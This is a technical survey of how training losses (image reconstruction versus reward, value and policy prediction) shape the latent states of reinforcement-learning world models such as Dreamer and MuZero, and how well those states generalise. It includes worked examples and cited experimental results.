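# How training signals shape the representations of learned world models, and how well those representations generalise

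## World models, latent states and the signals that train them

A world model is a neural network that learns from recorded experience to predict how an environment will respond to actions. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. With a world model, the program can simulate the consequences of an action instead of trying every action for real. Many designs compress past observations into a vector of numbers, the latent state, and predict changes in that vector rather than in raw images.

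The vector's contents depend on which errors train it. Dreamer, a series of agents from Danijar Hafner and collaborators at Google and the University of Toronto, learns its latent state largely by reconstructing the image. MuZero, from DeepMind, learns only from quantities that matter for choosing the next move, without reconstructing the image.

### Agent, reward, value

In a simple video game, a character walks through a maze and picks up coins worth one point each. A ghost patrols the corridors, and the game ends when it catches the character. Torches flicker at random on the walls and have no effect on play. The program that plays is the agent, and the game is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation (the image on the screen), takes an action (a step in some direction) and receives a reward (1 for a coin, otherwise 0). The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy.

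A single image is not enough to play well, because it does not show which way the ghost is moving and two different corridors can look identical. Murphy (2025), in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gives the agent an internal state that it updates from each new observation and its previous action.

The agent's aim is to collect reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The discounted return from step $t$ is

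$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a coin 15 steps away counts for 0.86 and a coin 17 steps away for 0.84, so the shorter route is slightly better. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there on average. It depends on the policy as well as on the state: the same junction is worth more to a player who is good at dodging the ghost.

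### Dreamer and its loss

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, an agent whose world model has a latent state with two parts, a memory $h_t$ and a set of discrete codes $z_t$. A recurrent network computes $h_t$ from the previous latent state and action, and an encoder produces $z_t$ from $h_t$ and the current image $x_t$. A dynamics predictor also estimates $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, so the model can run forward without images. Small networks called prediction heads take the latent state as input. One of them, the decoder, reconstructs the image, and two others predict the reward $r_t$ and a flag $c_t$ for whether the game continues.

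Training adjusts all of these networks together to reduce one number:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \Big[ \underbrace{-\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t)}_{\text{image}} \; \underbrace{-\ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)}_{\text{reward}} \; \underbrace{-\ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)}_{\text{continuation}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} \Big]$$

Each of the first three terms is large when a head gave little probability to what actually happened. The last two match the encoder's codes to the dynamics predictor's guess:

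$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p\,]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\,q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)\,]\big)$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's distribution over codes, $p$ is the predictor's, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two are. The symbol sg means stop-gradient.

A gradient measures how the loss would change if a weight moved slightly, and training shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient from an error in the reconstructed image flows back through the decoder and the latent state to the encoder. A stop-gradient leaves values unchanged in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it treats whatever produced them as constant. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ applies a stop-gradient to the encoder's output, so it moves the predictor towards the codes, while $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$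 applies one to the predictor's output, so it moves the codes towards the prediction, ten times more weakly. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ can still reach the encoder through earlier codes, because $h_t$ depends on them.

In the maze game, the five terms place conflicting demands on the encoder. The image term encourages it to keep everything the decoder needs to redraw the screen, including the character, ghost, coins, walls and torches. Because the error is summed over pixels, an object's influence depends on the area it covers, regardless of its effect on the game. The reward term trains the encoder to distinguish moments when a coin is collected from moments that only look similar, and torches have no bearing on it. The continuation term does the same for the moment of capture. The representation term penalises codes that the predictor could not anticipate, so it discourages the encoder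 from recording a torch's random flicker, which the image term encourages it to keep.

If the loss only matched codes to predictions, the encoder could emit the same code for every image and the predictor would always be right. This useless solution is called collapse. Two parts of the loss work against it. The reconstruction term penalises a constant code, which cannot reproduce a changing screen. The $\max(1,\cdot)$ switches each matching term off once the mismatch falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so training concentrates on the other errors.

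Dreamer uses separate networks for its policy (the actor) and its value estimate (the critic), and both learn from short imagined sequences of latent states. DreamerV2, the previous version of the agent, holds the world model fixed while these networks learn, so errors about value or policy never alter the latent state (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*).

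### MuZero, without a decoder

MuZero's model is trained mostly on those same errors. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) builds the model from three functions. The representation function, or encoder, turns recent observations into a latent state $s^0$. The dynamics function takes a latent state and an action, and returns the next latent state and a predicted reward. The prediction function predicts a policy and a value from each latent state.

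To train the model, MuZero encodes the observation at one moment of a recorded game, runs the dynamics function forward for five steps along the actions that the player really took, and compares its outputs with targets at every step:

$$l_t = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \big[\, l^{r}_k + l^{v}_k + l^{p}_k \,\big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The reward error $l^r$ uses the observed reward. The value error $l^v$ uses, in Atari games, the next ten rewards plus an estimate of everything after them. The policy error $l^p$ uses the output of a tree search, which explores many action sequences inside the model and concentrates on the promising ones. The last term only keeps the weights $\theta$ small. Gradients from all five steps flow back through the dynamics function into the encoder. The encoder therefore learns to produce states that stay useful after several simulated moves.

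This scheme has no decoder, and no loss term compares the latent state predicted for step five with the encoding of the actual image at that step. Schrittwieser and colleagues stress that the latent state does not have to hold enough information to reconstruct the observation, or match the true state of the game. They require value equivalence, which means roughly that planning inside the model gives the same values as planning in the real environment. In the maze game, no training target depends on the torches, so nothing in training requires the encoder to represent them. The same applies to an exit door if reaching it never earned a point.

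Many designs fall between the two. Murphy classifies world models by their training losses and lists EfficientZero, for example, which keeps MuZero's three signals and adds prediction of future latent states.

### Several signals, one latent state

When several heads read one latent state, the encoder is trained on the sum of their gradients, which makes it hard to tell what any one signal contributed. The ghost's position, for instance, helps both to reconstruct the image and to predict the end of the game, so either signal could have led the encoder to represent it.

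A stop-gradient between the reward head and the latent state can isolate the reward signal's effect on the representation. The head still learns to predict reward as well as it can from whatever the state contains, but its gradients no longer change the state. The agent therefore keeps the reward predictor it needs for planning. Removing the head altogether would also remove that predictor, so it would be unclear whether a change in performance came from the different representation or the missing predictor.

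Researchers can also examine the contents of latent states directly with a probe. They freeze the world model, record many latent states together with the true value of some variable, such as the distance to the ghost, and train a small predictor to estimate that value from the latent state. The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variable's variation that the probe accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The probe has to be small and the model frozen because otherwise the training might construct the information instead of finding it in the latent states. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) counts a variable as present only if such a probe recovers it on held-out data with a score above a threshold fixed beforehand.

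A successful probe shows that the model's state contains a variable in a readable form. It does not show that the policy uses the variable or which training signal supplied it. Vakalis points out that a model can also predict a variable's next value wrongly even when its state contains the current one.

A probe's failure is even weaker evidence than its success. In one of Vakalis's experiments, a linear probe looked for a hidden parameter that the model could infer only from how the environment responded to actions. The probe scored slightly below zero in every setting. Yet those responses improved the model's predictions by about 0.015 nats per token, so the model had learned something from them in a form or quantity that the probe missed. The result can also depend on which part of the latent state is probed. Vakalis gave an added prediction head in a Dreamer-style model access to both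 parts, and the head drew the information it needed from the memory $h_t$, while the codes $z_t$ did not carry it. A probe on $z_t$ alone would have suggested that the model lacked information it was using.

### Four kinds of new situation

Whether a latent state generalises is a separate matter from what it contains, and "new situation" covers several different things. In the maze game they would look like this:

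- Unseen levels: a new maze under the same rules.
- Unseen policies: the same maze, but with behaviour that did not collect the training data, such as a player who deliberately lures the ghost.
- New tasks: the same maze and ghost, but now the points are for reaching the exit.
- Changed appearance: the same maze and the same points, drawn in other colours.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify shifts by which part of the data-generating interaction changes: the starting state, how states produce observations, how the policy is executed, the dynamics or the reward. For example, a new task changes the reward, and new colours change the observations. An unseen policy may leave the environment unchanged but reach situations with little training data, which Wibowo and colleagues treat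 as a coverage problem. They also warn that success under one kind of shift does not establish success under another.

A latent state could support one kind of generalisation but not another. One that omits the exit door may work well in a new maze but be useless when the task changes to reward reaching the exit. One that records every torch may cope with the new task but go wrong when the walls are repainted. In the experiments in *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for testing world models, even mild visual changes sharply reduced planning success for most of the models.

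The strictest test of generalisation is zero-shot, with no further training in the new situation. One common measure is the generalisation gap, the difference between performance in training and in testing. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) recommends considering the gap together with the test score, because an agent that acts at random in both training and testing has a gap of zero.

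A high score in the training environment doesn't measure any of this, because the agent is tested on the same maze, colours and rewards it trained on, and the behaviour being tested also produced the training data. The agent does need to generalise somewhat to score well, since it meets screens it has never seen, but only within one game. Kirk and colleagues note that policies trained this way often do badly after slight changes to the environment, and sometimes fail when only the random seed for the starting position changes.

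Four benchmarks recur in this research. Atari is a set of several dozen old console games. The standard procedure is to train and test an agent on the same game, which *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a paper about a competition on the subject, calls "a significant flaw". Procgen, which Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), consists of 16 games with algorithmically generated levels. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game in which the agent gathers resources and makes tools in a randomly generated landscape. Meta-World has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pushing a block, and is suited to testing agents on new tasks.

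Procgen is the usual benchmark for testing agents on unseen levels. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) follows a protocol in which an agent trains on 200 levels in easy mode or 500 in hard mode, and is then tested on levels from the full range. A level's seed can change its layout, appearance and starting positions all at once, so we cannot tell from a poor result which of these changes caused it.

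### The DreamerV2 remark

In the DreamerV2 paper, Hafner and colleagues used stop-gradients to prevent either the image signal or the reward signal from shaping the latent state. Scores on some Atari games rose when reward no longer shaped it. The researchers suggested that representations not specific to previously experienced rewards "may generalize better to unseen situations".

The maze game illustrates a plausible mechanism for the suggestion. A latent state built from pixels would already include the exit door if reaching the exit later earned a reward, though it would also include the torches. The remark leaves unclear which kind of unseen situation it refers to, and the representation may generalise differently to a new reward than to a new maze.

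## Image reconstruction as a training signal, and the problem of irrelevant detail

Because reconstruction covers everything on the screen, it provides a rich training signal, but it also makes the latent state encode irrelevant details such as torches as well as exit doors.

### A target for every pixel

DreamerV2 shrinks each Atari screen to 64 by 64 greyscale pixels, so its decoder predicts 4,096 numbers at every time step. Its reward head predicts only one, which in many games is almost always zero. An agent that wanders through a maze without finding a coin therefore learns almost nothing from its reward error, but the image error trains its encoder from the first frame. Reconstruction also works on recordings that contain no rewards.

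*Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) argues that accurate reward prediction should in principle be enough to train an agent, but that rewards alone are too uninformative and noisy to teach an encoder what to extract from an image. It therefore describes reconstruction as a helper task.

The decoder's errors do not all count equally. DreamerV2 treats each pixel as the decoder's output plus random noise with a variance of 1. Apart from a constant, the image term is then half the sum of squared errors:

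$$-\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4096} (x_{t,i} - \hat{x}_{t,i})^2 + \text{const}$$

Suppose a ball occupies a single pixel and differs from the background by a contrast $c$. If the latent state omits the ball, the decoder draws plain background there, and the squared error is $c^2$. Now suppose the lighting over 2,000 pixels also flickers, randomly brightening or darkening them all by $0.1c$ in each frame. Omitting the flicker adds a squared error of $2{,}000 \times (0.1c)^2 = 20c^2$, twenty times as much as omitting the ball. The flicker is also easier to store, because one number describes it across all 2,000 pixels, while the ball's position takes two coordinates. An encoder with limited capacity therefore lowers the loss most by recording the flicker first, even if the game depends entirely on the ball.

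### Video Pinball

DreamerV2 may have run into this problem in the Atari game Video Pinball, where it scored 41,860 points. Random play scores 16,257, while Rainbow and IQN, two agents that learn values directly from experience without a world model, scored 466,895 and 415,833. Hafner and colleagues hypothesise that the reconstruction loss failed to produce a meaningful latent state because the most important object, the ball, takes up only one pixel.

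This is a hypothesis, though the arithmetic makes it plausible. A probe for the ball's position would test it directly. DreamerV2 also trailed in Star Gunner, with 7,800 points against 57,909 for Rainbow and 80,003 for IQN, so factors other than a one-pixel ball can also limit its score.

An agent that reconstructs images can still play Video Pinball well. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on DreamerV3, reports a score of 940,631, above MuZero's 775,304, and DreamerV3 still reconstructs images. But it has about 200 million parameters where DreamerV2 had 22 million, and its loss functions, optimiser and replay memory also changed. We therefore cannot tell from the higher score whether the ball was the original problem or which change solved it.

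### How the KL term filters detail

The KL term penalises the encoder for recording details that the dynamics predictor could not predict. The encoder keeps such a detail only if recording it reduces the image error by more than the penalty.

DreamerV2 multiplied the KL term by 0.1 for Atari and by 1.0 for continuous control (tasks such as moving a simulated robot's joints). Only a fifth of that weight applies to the codes, and the rest applies to the predictor, so the effective weight on the encoder was 0.02 in Atari and 0.2 in continuous control. Hafner and colleagues explain the difference by visual complexity. Complex scenes contain details that control does not require, and a strong penalty simplifies the codes, whereas in simple graphics a single pixel can matter and a strong penalty would erase it.

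The ball and the flicker show how such a penalty works. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1 and let $c = 0.3$. The predictor has tracked the ball and narrowed its current position to two neighbouring pixels, and the flicker is equally likely to go up or down. Recording either the ball's position or the flicker's direction takes one bit, or 0.69 nats. If the ball's position is not recorded, the decoder does best by drawing both pixels at half contrast, which gives a squared error of $c^2/2$ and adds 0.0225 to the image term. If the flicker's direction is not recorded, the image term rises by $10c^2$, or 0.9.

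| Setting | Charge for one bit | Ball (saves 0.0225) | Flicker (saves 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2, Atari | 0.014 | kept | kept |
| DreamerV2, continuous control | 0.139 | dropped | kept |
| DreamerV3, within the free nat | 0 | kept | kept |
| DreamerV3, beyond the free nat | 0.069 | dropped | kept |

The last two rows reflect the $\max(1,\cdot)$ in DreamerV3's loss, known as free bits. The first nat in each frame carries no penalty, and each further nat adds 0.1 to the encoder's loss. In a simple game where only the ball is hard to predict, the ball's bit fits within this allowance. In a busy scene, other details have already used up the allowance, so encoding a further detail is worthwhile only if it reduces the rest of the loss by more than the penalty it adds. The same setting therefore filters weakly on simple graphics and more strongly on complex scenes. Hafner and colleagues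 found that combining free bits with the 0.1 weight let them use the same settings in every domain. When they removed DreamerV3's robustness techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, KL balancing and free bits mattered most.

This simplified calculation considers only one frame. Knowing the ball's current position also helps predict the next frame, so a real encoder is more likely to keep this information than the table suggests. In this example, though, the encoder drops the ball once the KL penalty exceeds about 0.03 per nat and keeps the flicker until the penalty reaches 1.3, so no penalty makes it keep the ball and drop the flicker. The KL term filters out details that are hard to predict and reduce pixel error only slightly, whether or not they matter for the task.

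A motionless background adds almost nothing to the training loss under this scheme, because the predictor can carry it over from memory. The difficulty arises when the background is large and keeps changing in ways the model cannot predict.

### Moving backgrounds as a test

Standard benchmark images contain little irrelevant detail. The DeepMind Control Suite, for example, shows simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker or a pole on a cart, against a plain backdrop. To make the test harder, researchers replace the backdrop with video. The body, physics and rewards stay the same, but most of the image now shows movement irrelevant to the task.

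In *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control*, Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021) used videos of car journeys as backgrounds for six control-suite tasks and ran each method five times. They compared the methods with a deliberately simple agent that had no decoder and whose encoder learned from errors in predicting value, reward and the next latent state. Dreamer did well with plain backgrounds, but with the videos it failed on some tasks and scored below the simple agent on most. Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), a variant of Dreamer with a separate branch to capture the background, did moderately better than Dreamer but still worse than the simple agent.

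Dreamer and the simple agent differ in much more than the decoder, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reconstruction. Tomar and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison by adding a decoder to the simple agent. Performance fell when the decoder had to reconstruct the whole image. It was much better when the decoder had to reconstruct only the robot on a black background, although the agent still failed on one task, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target.

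Another of their results shows that a benchmark can easily hide the problem. Training on randomly cropped images was a popular way to improve such agents, and it seemed to make them robust to the videos. But the robot was always in the middle of the picture, so cropping removed only background. On two tasks, an agent trained with cropping had an average normalised score of 0.34. When the researchers zoomed the camera out, so that more background remained after cropping, the score fell to 0.23, the same as for an agent trained on flipped images, which lose no background. The spread between runs was about 0.1, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

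The simple agent relied heavily on rewards, and its latent states collapsed without its reward-prediction error. Tomar and colleagues point out that the same collapse can happen when rewards are sparse, because an agent that receives zero reward for a long time can predict reward perfectly from a constant state. Reconstruction guards against this, but when a video of traffic plays in the background, the state also encodes the traffic. In a task where the agent has to swing a ball into a cup, they found that reconstructing only the relevant objects was enough for robust performance. They tested this on only one task and supplied the relevant pixels themselves, so how an agent could find those pixels on its own remains open.

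### Reconstructing only the relevant pixels

Kim and colleagues developed partial reconstruction into a full method, Segmentation Dreamer, which builds on DreamerV3. The encoder still receives the complete image, but the decoder's target is a copy in which a mask has blacked out everything except the task's objects. The agent needs these masks only during training.

They tested the new agent on six control-suite tasks with driving videos in the background, for a million steps and with four runs per task. The test videos differed from the 100 used in training, so the scores also measure how well the agents cope with a changed appearance. Ordinary DreamerV3 failed on all six tasks. With exact masks from the simulator, the new agent did about as well as DreamerV3 trained without videos, except on one task. The new agent and ordinary DreamerV3 saw the same cluttered images and differed only in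 what the decoder had to draw, so the failure came from the reconstruction target and not from the clutter in the input alone.

The ball example suggests why masks help with small objects. Blacking out the background removes the flicker's $20c^2$ from the loss and leaves the ball's $c^2$ as one of the largest remaining errors. Kim and colleagues found the clearest advantage in Meta-World robot-arm tasks with small objects, such as pressing the button on a coffee machine.

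Outside a simulator, the masks have to be made, so Kim and colleagues used segmentation models, which label the pixels belonging to an object, and adapted them to each task with one to ten examples. These models sometimes miss part of an object, such as a robot's leg. The decoder then learns to leave the leg out of its reconstruction, and the encoder gets a weaker training signal to represent it. The researchers therefore added a second decoder that predicts the mask. Where this decoder finds an object and the segmentation model does not, training ignores the image reconstruction error.

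The second decoder reads the latent state through a stop-gradient, so its errors do not change the state. To test that choice, the researchers removed the stop-gradient. The table shows average scores, out of 1,000, with masks from a model that had seen one example per task.

| Task | Full method | Doubtful pixels not skipped | Mask decoder's gradients let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 730 | 719 | 439 |
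| Cartpole Swingup, sparse reward | 521 | 408 | 112 |
| Cheetah Run | 619 | 486 | 376 |
| Hopper Stand | 846 | 790 | 587 |
| Reacher Easy | 597 | 415 | 273 |
| Walker Run | 730 | 557 | 407 |

Letting the mask decoder's gradients through lowered the score on every task. The decoder's target covers the relevant objects but records only their outlines. Kim and colleagues note that its predictions were coarse and lacked the detail needed to predict intricate movement. Evidently, a training signal can target relevant objects and still make the latent state worse. The ablation covers only this extra decoder and does not measure the effect of stopping the image or reward gradients.

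In the sparse-reward version of Cartpole Swingup, the agent earns points only while the pole stands upright. Four rival methods, including two decoder-free variants of Dreamer, all failed to solve it with videos in the background. They had to learn what was relevant from infrequent rewards, whereas the masks provided that information in advance.

The need for that prior knowledge is also the method's main weakness. Kim and colleagues exclude Atari from its scope because it is hard to specify which parts of the screen are relevant. They say driving is also difficult because nobody can list every possible obstacle beforehand.

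### Giving the reward error more weight

A designer can also keep the image target and give the reward loss more weight. In *HarmonyDream*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that with DreamerV2's default weights, the reward loss was about a hundred times smaller than the image loss.

Experiments on three Meta-World tasks (pulling a lever, pulling a handle and hammering in a screw) compared reward loss weights of 1, 10 and 100. The larger weights made learning much faster. These scenes have no videos or other distractions, so an imbalance between the image and reward losses can slow learning even in a visually simple environment. Removing the image loss also hurt learning, and the results varied widely between runs.

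Ma and colleagues trained agents with different reward weights on the same recordings of the lever task, so differences in exploration could not explain the results. With the default weight, the model learned that the lever moves whenever the robot arm makes the right motion. In one sequence the arm failed to lift the lever, but the model predicted a lifted lever and the accompanying reward. A policy trained on such predictions learns to make the motion whether or not it lifts the lever. With the reward weight at 100, the model distinguished a lifted lever from a missed one, and its latent states gave better estimates of the true positions in the simulator.

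The best weight differs between tasks, so the researchers let training adjust it. Each loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ (image, reward and KL) gets its own learned scale $\sigma_i$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \left[ \frac{\mathcal{L}_i}{\sigma_i} + \log(1 + \sigma_i) \right]$$

A large $\sigma_i$ shrinks the corresponding loss, and the logarithm stops $\sigma_i$ from growing without limit. The best value satisfies $\sigma_i^2 = \mathcal{L}_i(1 + \sigma_i)$. An image loss of 100 then has a $\sigma_i$ of about 101 and contributes 0.99 after weighting, while a reward loss of 1 has a $\sigma_i$ of 1.62 and contributes 0.62. The ratio between them falls from 100 to 1.6. Using $\log \sigma_i$ instead would make the contributions exactly equal, but it would multiply a reward loss of 0.01 by 100 rather than 9.5, which can destabilise training.

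With this change, DreamerV2 succeeded in more than 75% of attempts at Meta-World's Push task and more than 90% at Assembly. The unmodified agent learned no useful policy for either. Across the robot tasks, the absolute gains ranged from 10% to 69%. The method also helped when the background and the robot's colours varied at random. It made little difference on Crafter and the ordinary control suite. This fits the explanation, because the important objects there are already prominent.

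If DreamerV2's reward error was also this small compared with its image error, blocking the reward gradient may have removed very little. But the size of a loss is only a rough guide to the size of its gradients, and Ma and colleagues measured the losses on robot tasks, whereas the DreamerV2 remark about reward concerned Atari.

### Sorting the contents of the latent state

Rebalancing changes how much of each kind of information the latent state holds, but still keeps all of it in one vector. Another line of work divides the vector into parts. In 2022 Tongzhou Wang and colleagues proposed Denoised MDPs. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of an environment with states, actions and rewards. According to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), the method classifies information by whether the agent's actions can influence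 it and whether it affects the reward.

In the maze game, the character's position is controllable and affects the reward. A trail of footprints behind the character is controllable but does not affect the reward. A bonus that the game awards at random affects the reward, but no action can influence it. The torches are neither controllable nor relevant to the reward. Denoised MDPs treats only information that is both controllable and relevant to the reward as useful, and adds an information penalty to the loss to separate it from the rest.

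Ignoring a random bonus is harmless, because it arrives whatever the agent does. A ghost that patrolled a fixed route regardless of the player would still matter, because a good player would need to know where it was even though no action could divert it. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* criticises Denoised MDPs on this point, for tending to overlook factors unrelated to control even when they might influence the reward. It also reports that the method had moderate performance and high variance with distracting backgrounds. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, reweighting the losses led to faster learning than Denoised MDPs did, so the more elaborate division brought no advantage there.

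Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3, compresses each video frame with an encoder trained only on reconstruction, without actions or rewards. Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) point out in *CausalDreamer* that this training does not separate what the agent can control, or what affects its reward, from everything else. They keep the encoder frozen and train a second network to sort its output into four groups. Only the two controllable groups receive the agent's action, and only the two reward-relevant groups are used to predict reward. On tasks without distractions, this raised the normalised score by 14%, to 0.199. When the background changed, the reward-relevant groups were largely unaffected.

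A second network of this kind can only sort the information that the encoder kept. If the frozen code omits a one-pixel ball, the second network cannot recover it. *CF-JEPA* (2026) avoids reconstruction and separates controllable from uncontrollable factors without reward data, but it would not cope with distractors that interfere with the task itself, for instance by blocking the view.

### Relevant to which task?

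Most of these methods define relevance by a single task. Kim and colleagues chose masks for one task, and Denoised MDPs and CausalDreamer sort information by its effect on one reward. If the task changes, the latent state may leave out something the new task requires, such as the exit door in the maze game. The argument for reconstruction is that it is more general. Hafner and colleagues describe the image signal as task-agnostic, and suggest that because Dreamer relies on it, future versions could pretrain on data without rewards.

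Even for a single task, relevance is easy to misjudge. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, Cheetah Run, in which a two-legged body has to run as fast as possible, was the exception among the tasks with exact masks. The researchers had included the body in the mask but not the ground, although the body's movement depends on its contact with the ground. The agent fell short of DreamerV3 trained without videos. When the mask included the ground, the agent learned faster and nearly matched DreamerV3.

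Reward can be an equally poor training signal. Tomar and colleagues found that performance dropped when they replaced their reward predictor with a linear one, which forces the latent state to encode reward in a linearly decodable form. They suspect that this removes information the policy needs. A walking robot's reward may depend only on the position of its centre of mass, but choosing the next movement also requires the angles and velocities of its joints. An image decoder must reconstruct the legs, so training with it pushes the encoder to record at least their positions.

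Reconstruction also favours details that cover many pixels, whether or not they will be useful later. A door that covers fifty pixels will probably remain in the latent state until a task requires it, but a key that covers one pixel may be lost for the same reason as the pinball. Training on every pixel would then not help an agent that later has to fetch the key.

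## Reward and value prediction as a training signal

MuZero has no decoder, so the number of pixels an object covers has no direct effect on the loss. A one-pixel key can matter as much as a large door if both affect the score equally. But the encoder learns about the key only from rewards and from the values and search results that depend on them.

### One training update

In each update, Schrittwieser and colleagues sum MuZero's reward, value and policy errors over the current position and five simulated steps. In Atari, the encoder starts from the last 32 frames and the 32 actions that led to them, and its latent state $s^0$ consists of 256 grids of 6 by 6 numbers. The dynamics function then produces $s^1$ to $s^5$ from the recorded actions without receiving any further frames. The value target at step $t$ is

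$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{9} u_{t+10} + \gamma^{10}\nu_{t+10}$$

Here $u_{t+1}$ is the recorded reward for the action taken at step $t$, and $\nu$ is the tree search's value estimate. The policy target records how often the search tried each action. In Atari $\gamma$ is 0.997, so a coin that the player picks up with the seventh action adds 0.98 to the current value target. The value error therefore trains the encoder to register the coin before the player reaches it.

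In MuZero, the gradient from a prediction five steps ahead passes back through the dynamics function five times before it reaches the encoder. MuZero halves the gradient at each pass, so it is scaled by 1/32 in total. Schrittwieser and colleagues use this halving to keep the total gradient on the dynamics function constant, but it also means that predictions about the near future influence the encoder most.

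No error term ties $s^5$ to the encoding of the real frame, so the two vectors can be completely different as long as they lead to the right rewards, values and policies. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), a theoretical study of the same scheme in linear systems, calls this implicit learning of the latent dynamics. MuZero's search relies heavily on this implicit learning. The search rules out illegal moves only for the current position, and deeper in the tree it depends on the network having learned not to predict them.

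The policy target may be an important part of the signal. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's objective with Q-learning, which trains a network only to estimate the return from each action. The agent learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. They suspect that search provides a stronger learning signal, although the Q-learning agent also played without search.

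### Value equivalence

The formal definition of value equivalence uses the Bellman operator, which performs one step of a value calculation. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state,

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\; s'\sim p}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big]$$

The operator adds the expected reward for one step to the discounted $v$ of the next state. Applying it repeatedly, from any starting function, converges to the true value of $\pi$. A learned model has its own operator $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, which uses the model's rewards and transitions instead of the real ones. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if

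$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi\in\Pi \text{ and all } v\in\mathcal{V}$$

*VPFlow* (2026), a planning method built on this principle, compares the permitted predictions to the level sets of the value function. If value were height on a contour map, a model could predict the wrong place as long as that place had the right height.

Enlarging either set can only shrink the class of permitted models. Suppose there are $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, that $\Pi$ contains $m$ sufficiently different policies, and that $\mathcal{V}$ contains $k$ linearly independent functions. Grimm and colleagues prove that the permitted transition models then form a set whose dimension is at most

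$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\big)$$

A maze with 100 positions and four actions has 39,600 free numbers in its transition model. With four policies (always up, always down, always left, always right) and 10 functions, the limit is 36,000. With 50 functions it is 20,000, and with 100 it is zero, so only the true model remains. With only one policy, 100 functions still leave a limit of 30,000, because they provide too little information about the separate effects of the four actions. The variety of functions matters more than their number, because a function that is a weighted sum of others already in the set adds no constraint.

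These results describe how a model's states may change, and they take the states themselves as given. MuZero, however, learns its encoder and its dynamics together. Grimm and colleagues leave open whether value equivalence also determines which state representations are suitable, so their theory does not directly show what information an encoder will keep.

### Proper value equivalence

With all policies and all functions, value equivalence permits only a perfect model, which would have to include the torches. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, avoid this by checking only the true value function of each policy:

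$$\mathcal{M}^\infty(\Pi) = \{\,\tilde m : \tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \ \text{ for all } \pi\in\Pi\,\}$$

Adding policies still shrinks this class, but the class usually contains many models even when $\Pi$ includes every policy. If the torches affect no policy's value, a model in the class can give them any behaviour. In a small grid of four rooms, one such model allowed diagonal moves that were impossible in the real grid, yet gave every policy its correct value.

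A policy that is optimal in any of these models is also optimal in the real environment if $\Pi$ contains every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state). If $\Pi$ omits even one, the guarantee can fail, because that policy might be the only optimal one and the model could undervalue it.

Grimm and colleagues connect this class to MuZero through a simplified version of its loss. They use squared errors, drop the policy term, treat the search's value estimate as equal to the network's, and assume that value errors are not concentrated in rarely visited states. For the policy $\pi$ that collected the data, they obtain

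$$\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}^{K}_\pi v_\pi\rVert^2_{d_\pi} \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\text{simplified MuZero loss}]$$

The left side measures how far the policy's true value shifts after $K$ steps of calculation inside the model, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. If the loss were zero, this error would also be zero on the states the policy visits. But the formula for $C$ gives at least about 4,800 with MuZero's Atari settings, so the bound allows a large error even when the loss is small. And in a game with random outcomes, the loss generally cannot reach zero.

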